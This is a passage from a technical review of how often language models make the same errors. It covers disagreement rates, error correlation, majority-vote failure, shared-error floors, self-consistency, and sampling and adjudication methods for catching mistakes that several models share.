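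Pairwise measures also can't determine how often three or more models all fail on the same question, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Suppose three models are each right on half of 1,000 questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong on 250 questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the other 750. Or all three could be right on 250 questions, with exactly two wrong on each of the other 750, so that all three never fail together. Every pairwise measure based on which answers are right or wrong is the same in both cases.

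### How often strong models disagree

Yang and Wang calculated disagreement rates from answers that other researchers had collected on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, and on a 448-question version of GPQA, a test of expert-level biology, physics and chemistry. Across all pairs of models, disagreement ranged from 16% to 76% on MMLU-Pro and from 17% to 70% on GPQA. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the range on GPQA was 17% to 32%, close to the 16% to 38% already given for MMLU-Pro.

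Yang and Wang conclude that similar scores conceal deep differences between models, which answer different subsets of the questions correctly. The rates do show that models with similar scores are not interchangeable. But they are also compatible with models being much more alike than chance would make them. For two equally accurate models on ten-option questions, the formulas above give these rates:

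| Accuracy of each model | Disagreement if errors were independent | Largest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 80% |
| 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 36% | 40% |
| 90% | 19% | 20% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

The two models in the running example are each 70% accurate and disagree on 36% of the questions. Independent models with that accuracy would disagree on half, so the pair's CAPA is 0.28. Two independent models at 80% accuracy would also disagree on 36%, but their CAPA would be about zero.

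The highest disagreement rate that Yang and Wang found among the stronger models on MMLU-Pro was 38%, about what two independent models would produce if each were 78% accurate. If both models in that pair were less accurate than that, they agreed more often than independent models with the same accuracies would. Two models that are each 70% accurate and disagree on 16% of questions would have a CAPA of 0.68. These figures assume ten options per question, but some MMLU-Pro questions have fewer, which changes the results only slightly.

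Scores have risen since those answers were collected, so the maximum possible disagreement has fallen. In June 2026, Chen tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 MMLU-Pro questions. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 85% right. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.38.

Chen gives no disagreement rates, but the formula for B allows an estimate. Two models with 85% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.38 would both be wrong on about 7% of questions. They would disagree on 16% of the test if their wrong answers always matched and on 23% if they never did. Independent models with that accuracy would disagree on 27%. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, the average correlation among 52 models was 0.25, which implies that two models with 85% accuracy would disagree on 19% to 25% of questions. These estimates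 are rough because they apply an average over all the tested models, including weak ones, to a pair of strong ones. Chen left the newest reasoning models out of the GPQA-Diamond figure because their results were incomplete.

As scores rise further, similarity becomes harder to measure. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They included a pair of models on a benchmark only if there were at least 30 questions that one or both sometimes got wrong. Only 562 of 703 pairs qualified on the 90 questions they used from AIME, a mathematics competition. They warn that several of their benchmarks had become too easy for the stronger models, which left few errors to compare. Comparing the best models' mistakes requires harder questions or many more of them.

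Error correlations from different kinds of task are not comparable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, far above the 0.38 for MMLU-Pro. But a forecasting error is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so two ideal forecasters who both gave a 70% chance to an event that did not happen would have the same error, even though neither had reasoned badly. Human forecasters are a more informative comparison, and their errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to the same paper.

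### What makes two models alike

Kim and colleagues looked for features of model pairs that predict similar errors. They used answers from 349 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers openly available models, and from 71 models, many of them proprietary, on Stanford University's HELM leaderboard. They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to a pair's agreement when both models are wrong, with the other features held fixed.

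| Feature of the pair | Open LLM Leaderboard | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

The last row sums three terms, one for each model's accuracy and one for the product of the two accuracies. The product term is positive, so a pair with one strong and one weak model shares fewer errors than a pair of average ones. Models of similar size also shared more errors on the Open LLM Leaderboard. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than having the same developer. The listed features and a few others account for 34% of the variation between pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 61% on HELM.

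Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ones. Again, models that tracked the human ratings more closely had more strongly correlated errors. The effect of a shared developer was about the same size as on HELM, but with only 20 models it could have been due to chance.

The choice of measure affects the result. Kim and colleagues repeated the Open LLM Leaderboard regression, this time measuring how often two models agreed on questions that at least one of them got wrong. The effects of sharing a developer and an architecture remained. The separate effects of each model's accuracy disappeared, leaving only the effect of the two accuracies multiplied together. Since the product of two below-average scores is also positive, this version predicts as much similarity between two weak models as between two strong ones.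 It supports the claim that models of similar ability resemble each other, but gives less support to the claim that stronger models are more alike.

The regressions also treat each pair of models as an independent observation, although every model on the Open LLM Leaderboard appears in 348 pairs. One unusual model can affect hundreds of data points, so the very small margins of error in the published tables probably understate the uncertainty. Tieman and Markou avoid this problem by resampling whole models when they calculate their margins of error.

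Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. On some tests, choosing a model from another developer now also makes little difference on average. In Chen's 2026 data, the error correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.40 for models from the same family and 0.38 for models from different families. On an easier mixture of subjects, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.46, respectively.

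Lower error correlation between models doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

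The formula for B shows how this can happen. If two models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will be wrong 4.2% of the time. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate model that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. If the replacement has an error rate of 15% at that same lower correlation, both models will be wrong 4.3% of the time, slightly more often than the original pair. Someone choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy as well as its origin.

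Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared errors from how models write. They collected 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' replies together. With C(x) for the compressed length of a text and xy for two texts joined end to end, the distance between x and y is

(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) ÷ max{C(x), C(y)}

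If two replies compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,500 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.5. The distance is smaller when the replies share more patterns. To remove the influence of length and of common characters, Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the bytes of each reply in random order, and kept only the part of the distance that could not be predicted from the shuffled texts.

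Model pairs with a greater remaining distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The link was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it fell to about half that with better measures of meaning. Difference in meaning alone predicted little or nothing. When five models decided answers by majority vote, groups chosen for this kind of diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The method needs no answer key for the task, so it could help someone choose a second model before labelled results exist.

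### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues examined the link between ability and similarity in 130 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, which kept large accuracy gaps from distorting the scores, and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its group. They excluded pairs from the same developer so that families of related models could not produce the result. Average CAPA rose clearly with accuracy on both benchmarks and within their individual categories.

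The trend was stronger among models that developers had trained to follow instructions. It also seemed to hold for Mamba models, which have a different internal design. These results and those of Kim and colleagues suggest that models from competing companies increasingly make the same mistakes. If so, as models improve, comparing them will expose a smaller share of their errors.

Another possible explanation is that questions differ in difficulty, whereas CAPA's idea of independence assumes that a model is equally likely to fail on any of them. Suppose that two models are each right 90% of the time on an easy half of a test and 50% of the time on a hard half, and that their errors are otherwise unrelated. Each scores 70%. They are both wrong on 13% of the questions instead of the 9% expected under CAPA's assumption, which gives an error correlation of 0.19. Shared difficulty alone therefore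 produces two thirds of the correlation in the running example. However, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not an important cause of the trend.

Some wrong options are more popular than others, which could also lead models to make the same errors. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and that better models may be more likely to choose them. Two models that both avoid the absurd options will agree more often when both are wrong, even if they weren't trained on the same material. CAPA counts these matches as similarity because its baseline assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the incorrect options.

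Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. If 5% of a key's entries are wrong, two models that answer every question correctly will each score 95%, agree on every question and have a CAPA of 1. As models approach the highest score a benchmark allows, more of their recorded errors will come from mistakes in the key.

In Chen's results, error correlation depends on the benchmark. The same 15 models had an average error correlation of 0.46 on the mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Chen warns that nearly solved benchmarks inflate the correlation. Similarity measured on a fixed set of questions may therefore rise as models improve, even if the models have not become more alike.

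High accuracy can also make a connection between models look weaker than it is. The supplement to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) assumes that each model has a hidden score for every item and decides by whether that score passes a threshold. It shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, pairs of models with the same level of agreement can have very different correlations between their hidden scores. With a hidden correlation of 0.46, two models at 70% accuracy have an error correlation of 0.29, as in the running example, but two at 95% accuracy have only 0.18. On this account, similarity scores would fall as models improved if the connection between them stayed constant, so the rise that Goel and colleagues observed would understate how much the connection strengthened.

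The rise in measured similarity is well supported for models from 2025 and earlier, because two teams found it with different measures. Its cause is less certain. The evidence for newer models is indirect, since Chen reports the level of correlation in 2026 but doesn't relate it to accuracy, and Tieman and Markou adjust for accuracy instead of estimating its effect. A direct test would compare old and new models on fresh questions that are about equally hard for each group. It would need a carefully checked answer key and a baseline that accounts for popular wrong options.

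### When a change of model changes a research result

Researchers increasingly use language models to label texts and then analyse the labels. Yang and Wang examined how replacing one model with another affects the conclusions. The risk of wrong conclusions is greatest when a model's mistakes are related to what the researcher is studying.

They demonstrated this with an invented drug trial of 10,000 patients, half of whom receive a new antibiotic. An annotator reads each patient's notes and records whether the patient had a bad reaction. In the simulated data the drug raises the logarithm of the odds of a reaction by 1.0, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Three simulated annotators then label the notes:

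| Annotator | Type of mistake | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| 2 | Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| 3 | Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Annotator 1 is the least accurate, but its labels give the estimate closest to the true effect. Its mistakes are random, so they shrink the estimated difference between the two groups of patients towards zero. Annotator 2 misses reactions mainly among people who took the drug, which makes the drug look safer than it is. Annotator 3 misses them mainly in the comparison group, which makes the drug look more dangerous than it is.

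Annotators 2 and 3 have error rates of 6.4% and 6.2%, so they can disagree on at most 12.6% of the patients. Yet the drug appears to multiply the odds of a reaction by about 1.4 under one annotator's labels and by about 4.2 under the other's. Two models with a low disagreement rate can therefore still lead to different conclusions. Where the disagreements fall also matters, and a researcher can check this without an answer key by comparing the disagreement rates in the treated and untreated groups.

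Yang and Wang then reanalysed two published studies with eight language models, run at temperature zero. The first, a randomised trial published by James Kim and colleagues in 2021, tested a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Trained people had scored the pupils' argumentative essays, and their scores showed an effect of 0.44 for essays on social studies. Each model's scores for the same essays showed a positive and statistically significant effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. For science essays, the estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.22.

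Agreement with the human scorers did not predict which model would come closest to the original result. GPT-oss-120B's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores (0.73) but produced a modest effect. Gemma-3-27B's scores had a correlation of 0.65 and produced the largest effect of the eight models.

All eight estimates from the models' scores for the social studies essays, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, were below the original human estimate of 0.44. Someone who had only the models' scores might have taken that range as a measure of uncertainty and ruled out the human estimate. If the human scores are right, the models share an error that comparing them with each other could not reveal. Random scoring errors may explain part of the shortfall, since they make a standardised effect smaller. The human scores may also contain errors, so the original estimate is only a reference point.

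The other study was about Russian state television. Rozenas and Stukal had found in 2019 that the country's largest state-owned network tended to credit Russian officials with good economic news and to blame bad news on foreign governments and markets. For their analysis, people recruited online recorded who was presented as responsible in each news fragment. Fragments were about 24 percentage points more likely to name Russian officials when the news was good than when it was bad.

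Some of the eight language models, including GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, reproduced this result. Two others, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, reversed it. With their labels, the same analysis of the same data made the network appear to connect officials more with bad news than with good.

Disagreement was much higher here than on the benchmarks. Pairs of annotators, including the original human coders, differed on 29% to 66% of the fragments. Gemma-3-27B and GPT-oss-120B, which supported opposite conclusions, differed on 50%. If every fragment has one right label, the error rates of those two models must average at least 25%. But a report may only hint at who deserves the credit, and Yang and Wang think the models interpreted the task differently. In that case, some of the disagreement comes from vague instructions, and a more accurate model would not remove it.

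All eight models can be downloaded by anyone, and several are small, so the results don't show how much the strongest models of 2026 would differ on the same texts. Yang and Wang recommend that researchers choose their model before seeing the results and repeat the main analysis with several strong but different models. They also suggest having people label a carefully chosen part of the data, which can expose errors that all the models share.

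## Errors that both models make

The running example contains 90 shared errors, and reviewing the disputes catches none of them. Researchers have measured how common such errors are for many pairs and panels of models, and the rates vary widely by task.

### How often wrong answers match

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both miss a question on the HELM leaderboard, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has four options, so models that picked wrong options at random would match one time in three. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average falls to 42%, while the rate expected by chance falls further, to 13%. Comparing the answers of two typical models would therefore expose about 40% of their joint failures on HELM and 58% on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

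A newer test gives a higher figure, though it may not measure quite the same thing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This appears to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, two models picking at random among three wrong options would already average 67%, because they would score 100% when they agree and 50% when they differ. Manrique and colleagues also don't state whether they included questions that only one model missed, which would count as 100%.

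All 15 models missed the same five questions. On two of these, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models tended to choose a concrete option instead. A third asked about a government resolution that the prompt did not include. Manrique and colleagues describe the fourth as ambiguous and the fifth as involving contested doctrine. Models can therefore share an error because of a common habit or a defective question, as well as a common gap in legal knowledge.

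An older study, Bradley's *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found the same mixture. It counted 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models then on record had answered wrongly. On some of these, the models' answers were spread roughly as widely as random choices would be. On seven, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option, and in six of those cases the answer key was wrong or the question had more than one right answer.

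When only two verdicts are possible, models that are all wrong give the same verdict, so comparing them can't reveal the error. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), Zhao and Li had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen grade 996 short answers by science students. Each model scored every answer three times, and an average of at least 3 out of 4 counted as a pass. The models disagreed about 155 answers. They agreed on the other 841, but were wrong about 89 of those (11%). A teacher who reviewed only the disagreements would have missed 36% of the answers that at least one model had misgraded.

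All three models misgraded the same 89 answers. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about four. But they used the same scoring guide and pass mark, and the official labels count incomplete answers as incorrect. The models gave incomplete answers about 2.5 out of 4 on average, not far below a pass. Some of the shared errors may therefore reflect where Zhao and Li set the pass mark.

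Gorbett and colleagues measured how often a claim is false when two models both accept it as true. For the typical pair, the rate ranged from 8% to 37% across three sets of claims about short texts, and was below 3% for simple factual statements, such as which of two numbers is larger. All were open models that answered yes or no without reasoning first, so the rates are probably lower for the best current systems.

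### When a majority vote fails

People who can't tell which of several models is right often take the most common answer. Zhao and Li's error counts are enough to calculate how often such a vote would have been wrong. The three models made 154, 159 and 169 errors, or 482 in all. All three were wrong on 89 answers, which accounts for 267 of these errors and leaves 215 spread over 155 disputes. One or two models were wrong in each dispute, so two must have been wrong in 60 disputes and one in the other 95. A majority vote would have been wrong on 89 + 60 = 149 answers, only five fewer than GPT alone.

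On the Colombian law questions, a vote among all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right roughly 98% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted. Someone without an answer key would not have known to trust Gemini, and choosing one of the 15 models at random would usually have given a worse result than the vote.

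Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. For n models with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more accurate models more weight barely helped, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

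All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 22 of the 51, their wrong answers differed, so comparing the models would have flagged these items. On the other 29, all nine gave the same wrong answer. These made up 9% of the 319 items on which the models were unanimous. Kohli had deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and took the majority label as correct, so some of the answers counted as wrong are defensible readings.

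A vote among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. Chen found that all 15 models in the main test failed on the same 3.0% of MMLU-Pro questions. On 330 MATH-500 mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on the same 17, or 5.2%, more than twice what Chen had predicted from pairwise correlations. When models answered GPQA-Diamond questions without seeing the options, all of them failed on the same 12.7%. Removing the options makes joint failure more common, but it also lets wrong answers differ in more ways, so a larger share of those failures may show up as disagreement.

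Voting across models can still be better than relying on one model's repeated answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) used Qwen3-235B to generate 12 solutions to each of 30 competition problems. Choosing the model's most frequent answer gave 36.7% accuracy, while choosing the solution that other models' answers supported gave 56.7%, the highest accuracy possible from those solutions.

The choice of models in a group also matters. The diverse groups that Tieman and Markou selected gave fewer wrong majority answers on every benchmark. The largest reduction was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, where the groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong majority answers per 100 questions. They also gave 1.2 fewer right ones and left 5.5 more questions without a majority, so much of the benefit came from turning shared wrong answers into visible disagreements.

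### A formula for the shared-error floor

Liu defines the shared-error floor as the share of questions on which a whole panel gives the same wrong answer. Its formula uses the models' average accuracy a, their average error correlation ρ, and the chance t that a model gives the most common wrong answer when it errs. Liu writes s instead of t, but s already stands here for agreement when both models are wrong.

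The calculation for two models, each 70% accurate with an error correlation of 0.3, has three steps:

1. **Accuracy.** If the models failed independently, both would be wrong on (1 − a)² = 0.3² = 9% of questions.
2. **Error correlation.** Some questions are harder than others. Liu assumes that each question has its own chance p of a right answer, the same for every model, and that p follows a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The average of p is a, and its variance has to be ρa(1 − a) to produce the correlation ρ. The share of questions that both models miss is the average of (1 − p)², which equals (1 − a)² + ρa(1 − a). Here that is 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 15.3%.
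3. **The common wrong answer.** Two models that both err give the most common wrong answer with probability t². Liu assumes that other wrong answers never match, so t² equals s. If t² is 0.6, which makes t about 0.77, the floor is 0.153 × 0.6, or about 9%.

The second step gives the same result as the earlier formula for B when the error rates are equal. The running example has an error correlation of 0.286, so its 90 shared errors in 1,000 are close to this result. For a panel of M models, the closed form is

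floor = tᴹ × [(1 − a)k ÷ k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) ÷ (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) ÷ (k + M − 1)], where k = 1/ρ − 1

Each bracket is the chance that one more model fails, given that all the earlier ones have failed. In the example, k is 2.33 and the first four brackets are 30%, 51%, 62% and 69%. They rise because each failure is evidence that the question is hard, so the next model is more likely to fail too. Four such models would all be wrong on 6.6% of questions, compared with 0.8% if they failed independently, and would all give the same wrong answer on 2.4%. Going from two models to four cuts the floor from about 9% to 2.4%, provided the new models are no more similar than the first two.

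Kohli's panel of nine models provides a separate check on the brackets. Given the panel's average error rate of 32.5% and correlation of 0.391, the brackets predict that all nine models will fail on 4.7% of items. All nine actually failed on 5.1%.

Liu tested the whole formula with a panel of four models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The predictions below come from a version that allows for several common wrong answers by replacing tᴹ with the sum of the M-th powers of their shares.

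| Benchmark | Questions | Measured floor | Predicted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 674 | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0% | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 1.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 14.3% | 15.5% |

The formula is off by an average of 0.9 percentage points, which is small compared with the 14.3% floor on MMLU-Pro but large compared with most of the other floors. On OlympiadBench, it misses almost half of the shared errors. The two AIME results are weak evidence, since a true floor of 1% would usually produce no shared errors in 30 questions.

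The test is also less demanding than it looks, because Liu measured accuracy, correlation and the shares of the common wrong answers on the same questions for which the formula then predicted the floor. In a stricter test, Liu took the wrong-answer shares from the other six benchmarks, and the predictions of the panel's accuracy were just as good. Liu does not report how accurate the predicted floor was in that test.

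The simpler version, with one common wrong answer, predicted a floor of 41% on MMLU-Pro. Liu attributes the fuller version's improvement to the additional wrong answers, but they can't explain it alone. The reported shares are 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04. Their fourth powers add up to 0.318, and the largest share contributes 0.316 of that. The two versions must have used different estimates of the largest share, so the result depends heavily on how one measures that share.

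The panel's accuracy is also strangely low. Its majority answer was right on only 37% of GPQA-Diamond and 46% of MMLU-Pro, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 85% on Chen's sample of MMLU-Pro. This is probably because the models were not given the answer options. The prompt that Liu prints has a slot for the problem and an instruction to give a final answer, but no mention of options. The GPQA answers that Liu quotes are numbers and phrases, not letters.

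Marking free-text answers against a multiple-choice key can count correct answers as errors. All four models gave the same "wrong" answer to six GPQA questions, and Liu found that two of these answers were correct but phrased differently from the key. In a third case, the models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ/mol where the key had 11.44 kJ/g, which Liu describes as the same quantity in different units. Models that could see the options might well have chosen the right one. The results therefore test the formula but don't measure how often current models share errors in science.

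### When one model agrees with itself

Developers often ask one model the same question many times and treat a consistent answer as a confident one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with data from 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. The answer was wrong in 48% of those cases (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%).

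Across all cases, gpt-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so looking only at its most consistent answers removed very little error. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. It passed the 80% threshold in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. When the course participants told this model to reason step by step, 28% of its consistent answers were wrong.

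Part of the consistency came from the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of gpt-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of them. Some questions may also have had faulty answer keys. The gpt-4.1 models date from 2025 and Ding did not test models trained to reason, so the 48% is not an estimate for the systems of late 2026.

Asking a model the same question many times and taking its most common answer can even make the result worse. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the most common of 64 replies will nearly always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of GPQA-Diamond problems for one small model and 66% for another.

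*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the models got 2.7 times fewer problems wrong, but on those problems they settled more often on a single wrong answer. A reasoning model's consistent answer is therefore more likely to be right, but its remaining errors are harder to find by asking the same question again.

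Ding also tested whether models from another company would expose these errors, using 46 GPQA questions and three Claude models. gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them. gpt-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both missed, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Given how often each model favoured each letter, 27% to 38% of these answers would have matched by chance. The results are consistent with the 60% match rate that Kim and colleagues found on HELM, but with 12 questions the margin of error is about 28 percentage points, and the result for Opus could be due to chance.

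### Checking the questions on which models agree

Asking each model about two claims, exactly one of which is true, can reveal some shared errors without a reviewer. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. On the three sets of claims about short texts, this check proved that at least 2% to 11% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The true figures were 8% to 37%. The check misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

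The rest requires outside evidence. The most dependable remedy is to draw a random sample of the questions on which the models agree and adjudicate each one as if they had disagreed. In the running example, 90 of the 640 agreed answers are wrong, or 14%. A random sample of 100 would contain about 14 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 22%, or between 50 and 143 shared errors. Adding the 360 disputes gives an estimate of 410 to 503 questions on which at least one model is wrong, which includes the true figure of 450. Narrowing the margin to about 5 percentage points requires a sample of about 185 questions.

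Often a reviewer only needs to know that the error rate is below some limit. If a share x of the agreed answers is wrong, a random sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. A reviewer who finds none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any x for which this probability is below 5%. For a limit of 5%, n has to be at least 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A quick approximation is that zero errors in n questions means an error rate of at most 3/n. Each error in the sample raises the number required:

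| Error rate to rule out | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers assume a large agreement set. A set of only a few hundred questions needs a somewhat smaller sample. The reviewer has to fix the sample size in advance, because someone who checks 59 questions, finds an error and keeps checking until the count looks acceptable will reach a favourable result too often.

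A single limit for a mixed set of questions can also hide a high rate of shared errors in one subject. Liu's panel was unanimously wrong on 0.4% of MATH-500 but 4.0% of OlympiadBench, and a sample drawn mostly from the easier problems would reveal little about the harder ones. The reviewer needs a full sample from each subject to make a separate claim about it. A third model is a poor substitute for the reviewer because it may repeat the errors that the sample is meant to find.

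## Settling disagreements and comparing two models on them

When two models disagree, adjudication means using outside evidence to decide which of them is right, if either is. This takes far more work than finding the disagreement, but the verdicts are enough to establish which model is more accurate and by how much, so the questions on which the models agree need no labels.

### From a dispute to a verdict

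The first step is to discard disputes caused by the test itself, such as those over truncated replies or two wordings of the same answer. The reviewer should then see the remaining answers in random order and without the models' names, because a reviewer who knows that one answer came from a better-known model may trust it more. For the same reason, the reviewer should not see the existing answer key or other reviewers' votes.

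Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which of a dictionary's meanings a word has in a given sentence. They selected 363 of 4,917 test items on which at least six of eight variants of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the existing label. Three professional lexicographers reviewed these items independently, without seeing the existing label, the models' choices or one another's verdicts. However, the screen highlighted the meanings that an earlier annotation or the models had favoured, without identifying the source. Reviewers were told that a highlight was not a hint, but it may still have influenced them.

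Testers have to fix the decision rule before anyone sees the verdicts, since a tester who has seen them can choose a rule to get the result they want. Philippov and colleagues required two of the three reviewers to agree on a meaning. At least two agreed on 307 items, and all three agreed on 124 of those. The agreed meaning replaced the old label on 211 items and confirmed it on 96.

Philippov and colleagues removed the other 56 items, which had no defensible label. At least two of the three reviewers said they could not choose a meaning for 27 of them, and no meaning won a majority on the other 29. Reviewers who could not choose also recorded whether no listed meaning applied, the dictionary's list was inadequate or the sentence was defective. An adjudicator who has to pick one of two answers can't report any of this, so the form needs at least two more verdicts, "both wrong" and "no single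 answer".

Outside evidence is anything relevant that the models did not produce, such as an official record, a calculation or the document a question came from. One item contained the sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth," which alone does not show whether "study" means an investigation or a written report. The next sentence mentions "the report", and all three lexicographers chose the written report. A model's explanation can help a reviewer find such evidence but is not evidence itself, however persuasive it is.

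### Experts, executable checks and a third model

| Adjudicator | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Minutes or hours per question | Influence from earlier labels; different views of fine distinctions |
| Executable checks | Work to write the check, then very little per question | Passing wrong answers that the check does not cover; rejecting right answers in an unexpected form |
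| A third model | Usually very little per question | Repeating a disputant's error; preferring a certain style |

Expert time adds up quickly. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two education researchers took an average of 2.8 minutes to label each disputed passage and explain their choice in writing. At that pace, one expert would need about 17 hours for the 360 disputes in the running example, and a panel of three would need about 50 hours between them. Experts also disagree with each other. The lexicographers' verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The items they judged were unusually hard, but the items sent to adjudicators nearly always are.

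A program can settle some disputes by running code, checking a proof or recalculating a number, but it can accept a wrong answer if it tests the wrong property. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) classified 1,495 wrong outputs from models that had written formal descriptions of logic, scheduling and planning problems. Of these, 1,230 (82%) ran without an error message, so a program that checked only whether the outputs ran would have accepted them.

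A third model is cheap enough to judge every dispute. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI judges on 200 pairs of replies that other models strongly disagreed about. Three language researchers chose the better reply in each pair. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the researchers' majority on 94.5% of pairs, GLM-4-Plus on 93% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 92.5%.

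Checking Claude's verdicts against Gemini's would have caught few of the cases where Claude disagreed with the human majority. Claude disagreed with the majority on 11 pairs and Gemini on 15, but the two judges disagreed with each other on only 10. By the earlier formula for the disagreement rate, Gemini therefore gave the same verdict as Claude on about 8 of Claude's 11. Some of these pairs may be matters of taste, where the human majority was not necessarily right.

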